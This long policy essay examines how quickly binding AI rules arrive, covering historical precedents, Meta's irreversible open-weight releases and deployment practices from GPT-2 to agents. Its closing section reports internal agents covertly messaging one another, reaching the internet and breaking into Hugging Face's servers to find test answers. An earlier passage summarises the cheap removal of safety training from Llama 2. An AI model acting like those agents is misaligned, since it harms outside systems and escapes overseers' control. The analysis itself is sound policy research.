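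Little had become irreversible by 1976, mostly because the scientists had paused first. They were a small community with a common funder and no product to sell yet. Frontier AI developers have many products to sell and rely on private money, so a condition attached to public research grants would hardly affect them.

### The Atomic Energy Act

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of the country's fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also restricted information about weapons and nuclear materials, no matter who had produced the information, and allowed the death penalty for passing secrets with intent to harm the United States.

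No other law in the table went as far, but Congress had an unusually easy job because the Army already ran the programme under wartime powers and no private nuclear industry existed to resist. Much of the debate in Congress was over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes posted on the forum LessWrong in 2013, questions whether "lag" applies to a weapon the government controlled from the start.

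The Act also came too late to prevent the United States from destroying two cities or spies from passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. As an American statute, it had no control over what physicists in other countries had learned, even though it could control uranium in Tennessee.

In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors if they got a licence first. Nuclear companies therefore started under a general prohibition that the government relaxed, whereas AI companies started with general permission. A legislature that wanted to license AI companies would have to take some of that freedom away from existing businesses.

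### China's generative AI measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Existing laws on cybersecurity and data gave the regulator authority, so it did not need a new statute, and it already ran a registry of algorithms under rules from 2022. The final version was softer than the draft. For example, it dropped a requirement that generated content be true and accurate, so even a four-month process left some room for criticism.

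The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, label generated content, handle complaints and prevent prohibited content, which includes discrimination and incitement to subvert the state. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most public chatbots, must also undergo a security assessment and register.

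A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment:

- The company draws up at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- It also compiles at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample.
- The regulator reviews the results before the service opens to the public.

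Registration is therefore close to a licence. Baidu had been testing its Ernie Bot with selected users since March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once it had clearance. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Neither the EU's AI Act nor any American state law requires a developer to get this kind of permission.

The measures mostly don't cover catastrophic risks. The 31 risks are mainly about political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, personal rights and unreliable answers, so a model could pass while being very good at breaking into computers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 discusses loss of control and help with biological weapons, but it is voluntary. The measures also exempt research, development and internal use that involve no service to the public, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally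 without registering anything.

The measures arrived before chatbots had become established in China. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, and domestic chatbots were still mostly being tested. The government's control over which online services people can reach helped keep chatbots from becoming established sooner.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Members of the European Parliament added the EU's newest prohibition, a ban on AI "nudifier" apps, to the Digital Omnibus, a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025 for other reasons. After that proposal, sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, caused outrage, which Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes as the background to the ban. Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May, and it applied from 2 December.

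*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording of the ban, which prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban applies both to apps built to make such content and to systems that reach the market without reasonable measures to prevent it, as *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) explains. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures.

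For this one kind of output, providers must meet a legal requirement before release. The fine for violating it is up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to mitigate a systemic risk, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, is 3% of turnover.

By December, people had already shared the Grok images, and anyone with a suitable open-weight image model could make more at home. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU as the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A day or so is too short to judge enforcement, but anonymous website operators may have no European business to protect, unlike a large company such as xAI.

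### The chip-access rule

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, in which the Commerce Department concluded that export controls did not cover providing cloud computing. The House passed a bill to close the gap, but the Senate did not pass it.

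In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia has since reinstated him. Days after the resignation, the Commerce Department issued a rule that took effect on 19 November. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment.

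Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for roughly 15,800 units:

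12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If those chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, they would take a little over a year to do 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. So a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power from one data centre for ordinary business, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Linked data centres count as one, but a company might try renting from several unconnected ones.

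The rule can't affect models that Chinese companies have already trained on rented chips. Data centres already serving those companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", a real threat to a business that has to keep buying new chips.

This rule was arguably not fast. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American* (2026), and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back restrictions to avoid damaging relations with China. Officials who already have the power to act within days can still wait years to use it.

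It also lets them change their minds. In January 2025 the department had created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That May, a new administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and the chip rule later formally removed the control on weights, which had been in the regulations for 22 months.

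### How long rules usually take

Six cases chosen for their interesting dates can't give a base rate for regulatory delay. To get one, a researcher would have to collect rules without knowing in advance how late they were and count the technologies that never got a rule, which few people have tried. According to the 2013 LessWrong notes, most research modelled delays in industries that were already heavily regulated, such as insurance and utilities.

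The best figures cover particular institutions. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) reports that EU laws in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term took an average of 17 months if concluded at first reading and 39 months if they went to a second. The AI Act took 38 months, more than twice the average for laws concluded at first reading, as it was. The Omnibus took under eight months. These averages exclude proposals that failed, the years before a proposal was made and the wait before a law applies.

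American agencies can be much slower. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took from 15 months to 19 years to issue each standard between 1981 and 2010, and more than seven years on average. Rolf Halden and Robert Lawrence analysed 143,000 papers and estimated that regulators act on chemicals about 14 years after safety concerns are recorded, according to Newser's *We're Regulating Chemicals All Wrong*.

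One dataset deals with AI directly, but it is weak. Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond*, a blog post from a project on robot safety, lists 90 AI failures and vulnerabilities and gives a median of 5.6 years from the first public documentation to when an authority can enforce a rule. That median comes from nine cases because the other 81 have no enforceable rule yet, and leaving them out makes governments look faster than they are. But many of the 81 are recent, and some are laboratory attacks that may never need their own rule.

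This evidence suggests that a year is unusually quick for a binding rule, even counting from a formal proposal. It is not enough to estimate the probability that a rule for frontier models will arrive within a year.

### What the fast cases had in common

| | Narrow target | Visible harm | Existing power or process | State control of a scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, the Army's wartime programme | Yes |
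| China's measures | No | Not yet | Yes, the internet regulator | No |
| Nudification ban | Yes | Yes | Yes, a bill already in progress | No |
| Chip-access rule | Yes | Yes | Yes, export controls | Yes |

An existing power or process is the only factor that appears in every row, and the NIH had one too. Visible harm helps with timing but isn't enough, or Congress would have regulated car design decades before 1966.

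Other quick responses fit this pattern. The shortest delay in the Failure First data is 65 days, between a Waymo robotaxi's near miss with a school bus and the recall that followed. In that case, a regulator already had authority over that kind of product. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed, the Securities and Exchange Commission took about a month to approve automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks. According to the LessWrong notes, it did little about high-frequency trading in general in the following years. Regulators with existing powers seem good at fixing a failure everyone has just seen, but much slower to address the practice behind it.

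An existing power doesn't guarantee speed either. OSHA already had the power to issue standards when they were taking seven years on average. Experts and officials told the GAO that procedural requirements, shifting priorities and demanding judicial review caused the delays. OSHA could also issue emergency standards, but as of 2012 it had not issued one since 1983, because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble. The emergency halt orders in the SAFE AI draft could also go unused if courts demand strong proof before an incident.

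Weak opposition probably matters as much as anything in the table. Hardly any legislator wants to defend nudification apps, and in 1946 there was no nuclear industry to object. Nvidia was a powerful opponent of the chip rule, but the rule came out the week after the company's chief executive resigned.

### Training and releasing a frontier model

These conditions hold best for the release of a closed model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to get two Anthropic models offline within hours, and the European Commission can now order a withdrawal. A fast binding response is realistic if a closed model has a specific, demonstrable flaw, but even a next-day order is much less useful for an open-weight model.

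Existing powers cover training much less well. Chips are scarce and governments can count them, but American export controls apply at the border, so a company that buys chips for a data centre in Texas doesn't need an export licence. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden did use an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. His order didn't require them to get permission for those runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

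The target is also broader. An inspector can find out in minutes whether an app will undress a photograph, but testing whether a model would give a novice serious help with a pathogen takes careful trials, and experts may disagree about the results. The training run that produces that ability also improves the model's coding and medical advice, so a rule against the run would have many more opponents than a ban on nudification.

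The harm from training is hard to see from outside until something escapes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the incident was visible enough for California to sue the company, as Johnson reported. Governments also responded with information requests, a voluntary accord and new bills, but by early December none of these had given an official the power to refuse a training run. The Atomic Energy Commission had that kind of control over nuclear work because it owned the material and the plants. The closest equivalent now before Congress is the SAFE AI draft's proposed limit on the inputs to AI development.

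## Meta's open-weight releases, which cannot be recalled

On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Anyone who downloaded the files can keep using them, whatever Meta, a court or a legislature later decides. Since 2023 Meta has moved from restricted access to open release, then to closed models, and then to a mixture of the two, and no law required any of these changes.

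### Why Meta can't take the weights back

A model's weights are numbers stored in ordinary files. At 16 bits each, Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four platforms that offered the files on release day, including Hugging Face and cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Outsiders then make their own copies, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a converted version that people can run with free software. A court could order Meta and the four platforms to delete their files, but it has no list of the people who already have copies, many of whom live in other countries.

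Meta also can't see what people do with the copies. Anyone using a closed model sends each request to the developer's servers, where the developer can check for misuse and suspend the account. Someone who runs Muse Spark Open on their own hardware sends Meta nothing. According to Meta, the whole model fits on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

Because Meta cannot recall released weights, it also has trouble repairing them. If researchers find a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can change the model on its servers, and every user gets the new version. Meta can publish corrected weights, but each user decides whether to install them, and someone exploiting the flaw will keep the old files.

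Even the safeguards inside the model can be removed. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 and kept its general abilities. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release and reported strong safeguards across the risks it measured, but those results apply only to the model as Meta published it. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for training the model further. Most people who use such tools want to adapt a model to their own work, but the tools also work for someone who wants to remove the refusals.

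Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training intended to put the knowledge back. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, though. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as fixing it. A developer also has to filter before the main training run, long before anyone outside the company knows what the model can do.

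Closed models are much easier to withdraw, as Anthropic's response to the Commerce Department's June 2026 order showed. A similar order against Muse Spark Open could stop Meta from distributing it but could not disable copies people had already downloaded. Developers of closed models keep this control only as long as nobody steals or leaks the weights, as Meta learned from its first large release.

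### From the LLaMA leak to Muse Spark Open

| Date | Model | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta offered them to approved researchers, and someone leaked them |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Published, including the largest version |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Meta published two versions and held back the largest |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
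| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Published |

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and considered researchers' requests for the weights case by case. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta got some copies taken down, but others kept circulating. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in a letter how the company had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA. The letter had no legal force, and six weeks later Meta let the public, including most businesses, download Llama 2.

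Zuckerberg gave his reasons for open release in a July 2024 essay. Fortune (2025) quotes his argument that open source would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* also reported a business reason, which was that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system that could restrict what Meta built. He added in the essay that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, didn't make its money from selling access to models. But his commitment was conditional, since he had said on a podcast that year that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe.

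Meta published Llama 3.1 with the essay. The largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is almost four times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, but the Act entered into force nine days after the release, and its duties for new models began a year later. The total was below the 10^26 operations at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a training run. A week after the release, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor their risks. Officials had considered whether to restrict open weights and chosen to leave the decision to release them to developers.

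Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. According to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026), Meta then hired a new team, formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and began to prioritize proprietary models it could charge for. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. By then the essay's point about revenue was much weaker, because Meta was starting to sell access itself.

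Zuckerberg announced a partial return to open release on 10 August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Meta released Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence the same day. The model has 30 billion parameters and can run on a PC with a single graphics card. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow "in coming weeks". Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time.

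Meta kept the promise a little over nine weeks later by releasing Muse Spark Open, but by then it had better models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without deciding whether to publish the weights. It then launched Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology.

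Meta therefore seems to publish a model's weights once it has something better to sell. Waiting may well be safer than publishing immediately, because Meta had at least nine weeks to see how people misused version 1.2 on its own servers. But waiting also protects Meta's revenue, so the pattern is little evidence of which Meta would put first if safety and revenue came to conflict.

### Testing before the October release

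Meta evaluated Muse Spark Open under its own safety framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and reported that the model met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results alongside the weights and said a full evaluation report would follow soon. Meta named no outside evaluator in the announcement.

Releasing a model before its full report would be a minor fault if the model were closed, because a critic who found a serious mistake in the report could still persuade the company to withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the critic can only influence the next release.

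Some binding rules applied by October 2026, though none required an official's approval before release. California's SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework enforceable. The AI Act requires more if a model has systemic risk, but it is unclear whether Muse Spark Open passes the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The model's training compute depends on the 42 billion parameters it uses for each token, not its larger total, so it would reach the threshold only after about 40 trillion tokens. Meta did not give the amount of training data in its announcement.

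Kitson suggests that Meta's strategy fits the AI Act's exemption for open-source models, which spares their developers some of the documentation. This explanation is plausible for Glimmer, which has a standard open-source licence. It is weaker for Muse Spark Open, because that model's licence limits commercial use and the Commission's guidelines reserve the exemption for licences without such limits. The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk.

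Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of Meta's votes, wrote in the August essay that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. The October announcement doesn't mention the directors. Even if they reviewed Muse Spark Open, they used a procedure Meta had created voluntarily two months earlier.

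### Rules for weights that are already out

After a model's weights are published, a later law can still require the developer to complete its documentation, as the AI Act does for older models by August 2027, or make hosting services remove the files. Removing them from the main platforms would probably stop most casual users, but a determined user would need only one remaining copy.

Licences have a similar limit. Llama 4's licence did not allow companies based in the EU to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A European bank would take that restriction seriously because Meta could sue it, but the files still work in the EU.

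Export controls usually exempt published weights. When the Commerce Department created its short-lived control on model weights in January 2025, it exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting a capability that anyone could download would have achieved little. Each stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models under control, so a company could have narrowed the rule's scope without officials' agreement.

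China took a similar approach in October 2026, when its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of them through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

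The exemption is sensible because a licence requirement would not recall files that people around the world already have. But the exemption also gives a developer that expects restrictions a reason to publish early, as the AI Act's 2025 cut-off did. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, which may reduce the rush to publish.

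The simplified licence could matter more than the exemption in the long run. Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models, and even a simple licence requirement could give Beijing a chance to stop a release before the weights are public. It is hard to predict how often it would do so. The ministry has said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and China gains influence when foreign developers build on its models.

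### How much warning regulators get

Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability is likely to appear first in a model whose developer can still withdraw it. Regulators then have some time before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Two estimates from late 2026 indicate how long.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, compares scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It puts the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, looked only at cybersecurity and found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,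 October 2026).

The difference suggests that the lag depends on the skill. General benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities, because training a model on a stronger model's answers can raise its scores more than its reliability on long tasks. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a model three months behind the leader would have a time horizon a little over half as long, and a model six and a half months behind would have one between a quarter and a third as long.

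Hardly any legislature works that fast. Even the EU's Digital Omnibus took about eight months, and the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI draft is six times Raschka's lag. Only an authority that already has the necessary power could reliably act in time.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. If open-weight models were six or seven months behind its hacking abilities, they would have matched them in October or November, before Congress had passed any law on frontier models. Epoch AI's figure is an estimate of the general gap, so the actual date could be some months earlier or later.

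A few months can still be useful for preparation. Software companies can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before criminals have an equivalent, which was part of the reason for giving trusted partners early access to Mythos. Governments could also prepare earlier if they learned about a closed model's capabilities before its release. Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories voluntarily give the government intermediate versions of new models during training so that officials can strengthen critical systems, but he opposes using this time to delay releases. If every leading laboratory took part, governments might get weeks or months more warning.

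The lag can also shrink suddenly, because it depends on what the leading companies choose to publish. When Meta launched Muse Wonder, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta claimed the model matched ChatGPT and Claude, but that the company had not said whether it would publish the weights. If the claim was right, publishing them that day would have cut the lag to almost nothing.

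### The case for openness

Zuckerberg's main argument for open release is about power. He told Axios that he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others discuss. In his essay, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases regardless of the merits, but if everybody had one, the courts would work better than they do today. Similarly, he argues that if only one person had the ability to hack, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, defenders would use it to repair their systems.

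The argument depends on whether defenders can use a capability as quickly and effectively as attackers. In software they often can, because a company that finds a flaw can send a fix to millions of machines within days, although hospitals and power stations tend to install fixes slowly. Defence is much harder in biology, and equal access to a model would not give both sides an equal chance, because an attacker might need only one pathogen, while defenders could have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine for a whole population.

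Zuckerberg accepts that biological risk calls for humility, notes that misuse has been rare so far, and writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples emerge. This is a reasonable plan for a closed model, but once weights are published, the adjustment would affect only later models, and whoever caused the first harm would still have the old one. His other proposal, to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, is stronger because it would still work after the weights are released.

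Platformer objects that the essay redefines AI safety as a question of who has power, when recent incidents raise the question of whether anyone can control the systems. Distributing a model that deceives its users would expose more people to the deception. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path is one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and that governments should facilitate a pause on advanced AI. When Zuckerberg published his 2024 essay, Time noted critics' warnings that open models had already contributed to deepfakes.

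Releasing weights also distributes power less widely than Zuckerberg's argument implies, because people need computing power to use them. Muse Glimmer will run on a good home computer, but few households own two high-end Mac Studios, and a company with a data centre can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Zuckerberg partly relies on this inequality when he argues that defenders will have more computing power than criminals.

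Outside research is a firmer benefit. Researchers with the weights can examine a model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on the same version years later, and publish results the developer might not welcome. The $200 experiment on Llama 2 was possible because Meta had published the model. Volunteers also build tools the developer never planned. About a week after the LLaMA leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which let people run the model on a laptop. Meta now lists llama.cpp among the programs that support Muse Spark Open.

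Competition is another reason, because a business with the weights can choose among several hosting companies or run the model itself, so no single supplier can raise its price or withdraw the product. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Customers who ran open-weight models on their own machines lost nothing when Anthropic's two models went offline in June, so the fact that nobody can withdraw a model is a reason for them to use it.

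The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The company defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Some closed developers offer unrestricted access to vetted defenders, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. Still, Hugging Face had the expertise to run and direct a large model in an emergency. A small hospital may lack that expertise and might get more help from a closed service that somebody else maintains.

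### What one company's restraint changes

If Meta had kept Muse Spark Open closed, more capable open-weight models would still have been available. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, three months before Meta's model. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and Beam (from the American company Reflection), more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 later in October. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, less than seven weeks after Meta's release, and Raschka ranked it the best American open-weight model.

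In late October, a criminal looking for the most capable model to download would therefore have had little reason to choose Meta's. Keeping Meta's model closed would have prevented little misuse, unless it was unusually good at something dangerous or people trusted it more because an American company had made it. For the same reason, publishing it brought only modest benefits, except to customers who can't or won't use Chinese models.

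A simple calculation shows how the effect of restraint depends on the number of other developers. Suppose five companies can build a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing the weights:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If one of the five rules out publication, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. If only one company has the ability, keeping its model closed reduces the chance from 20% to zero. The 20% is invented, but with other values too, one company's restraint matters most when it is alone at the frontier and matters less as others catch up.

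Companies influence one another's decisions, so restraint could be more or less valuable than this calculation suggests. Meta's early Llama releases made open weights a normal way for a large company to compete, and if Meta publicly refused to publish a model with a particular ability, Amazon or Mistral might find it easier to refuse too. But Zuckerberg argues that if American companies hold back, developers will build on Chinese models instead. Lambert's count suggests that developers were already doing so before October.

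A federal rule against publishing certain weights could do more, because it would cover Meta, Amazon and Reflection. But it would not cover Moonshot, so Americans could still download Moonshot's next model unless the Chinese government stopped its release. To control what is available for download, governments would have to coordinate, or at least restrict the same capabilities for their own reasons.

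If Meta is right that Muse Wonder has reached the frontier, however, no open-weight developer could have published an equivalent in October, and by Raschka's estimate the best of them would need about three months to catch up. During those months, Meta's decision to keep the weights closed limits access to that level of capability more than any rule on open weights now in force. Meta can reverse that decision at any time, and no statute requires it to seek approval first.

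## Deployment practices set before the rules: ChatGPT, agents and internal use

OpenAI took nearly nine months to release its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but about two weeks to turn an unreleased chatbot into ChatGPT in 2022. No law set either schedule. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google were all offering chatbots of their own. A company can't switch off a model once it has published the weights, but it can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers. By the time it does, though, users and rivals may have adjusted to the chatbot in ways the company can't easily reverse.

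### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, and watched for misuse in between. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. The final increase in size therefore added little credibility, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

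Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and they couldn't check its claims because they couldn't run the model. The delay also worked only as long as nobody else built an equivalent model. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, published a full-size version they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private. In June 2020 it began letting approved customers use the model through its servers, and it dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

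In mid-November 2022, OpenAI executives told staff to get a chatbot ready quickly because they feared a rival would release one first, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023. ChatGPT came out 13 days later, on 30 November. It ran on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had sold similar models to software developers for months, so managers treated the launch as a low-key "research preview". The highest guess in a staff sweepstake, according to The Atlantic, was 100,000 users in the first week, but a million people signed up in five days.

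OpenAI's nonprofit board had a public mission, controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on a podcast in 2024 that nobody told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that it learned of the release on Twitter. By her account, the board had no chance to restrain the decision. The free, simple interface brought in the public, though in the managers' defence, few boards expect to vote on a new interface for an existing model.

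Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 and kept it mostly in-house. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to be more conservative. By January, the New York Times reported, a company presentation proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept. Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers on 7 February 2023, 69 days after ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic, which had finished training its first Claude model the previous summer and held it back, released Claude on 14 March. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later.

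Two companies were holding back voluntarily, and both stopped within four months of a competitor's launch. Careful testing continued after ChatGPT launched, since OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were getting days to examine OpenAI's models, when they had once had months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

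### Agents that act on other people's systems

Unlike a chatbot, an agent takes actions such as running commands, filling in forms or logging in to services, often for hours with little supervision. Anthropic offered a model that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025. Early coding agents usually asked the user to approve each command. Approving hundreds of commands is tedious, so companies decided on their own to add modes that let the agent continue without asking, and their rivals offered similar ones.

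Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which a person can ignore, an agent's mistake can affect someone else's computer before anyone has read anything. This happened several times in 2026 with agents that OpenAI was running internally.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-known case. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and offline. By 26 May, one had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the managers who later dealt with the problem didn't know how significant these events were.

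The agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it by 8 July, which erased the messages, and resumed its tests of the models' hacking ability. The agents had a new message board the same day. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. After a security alert at OpenAI on 19 July, staff found the connection between the agents and the breach the next day. OpenAI disclosed it to Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

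OpenAI alone decided to restart the tests on 8 July, and it needed nobody's permission. It had also chosen to run them with reduced safeguards. It already monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It now says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

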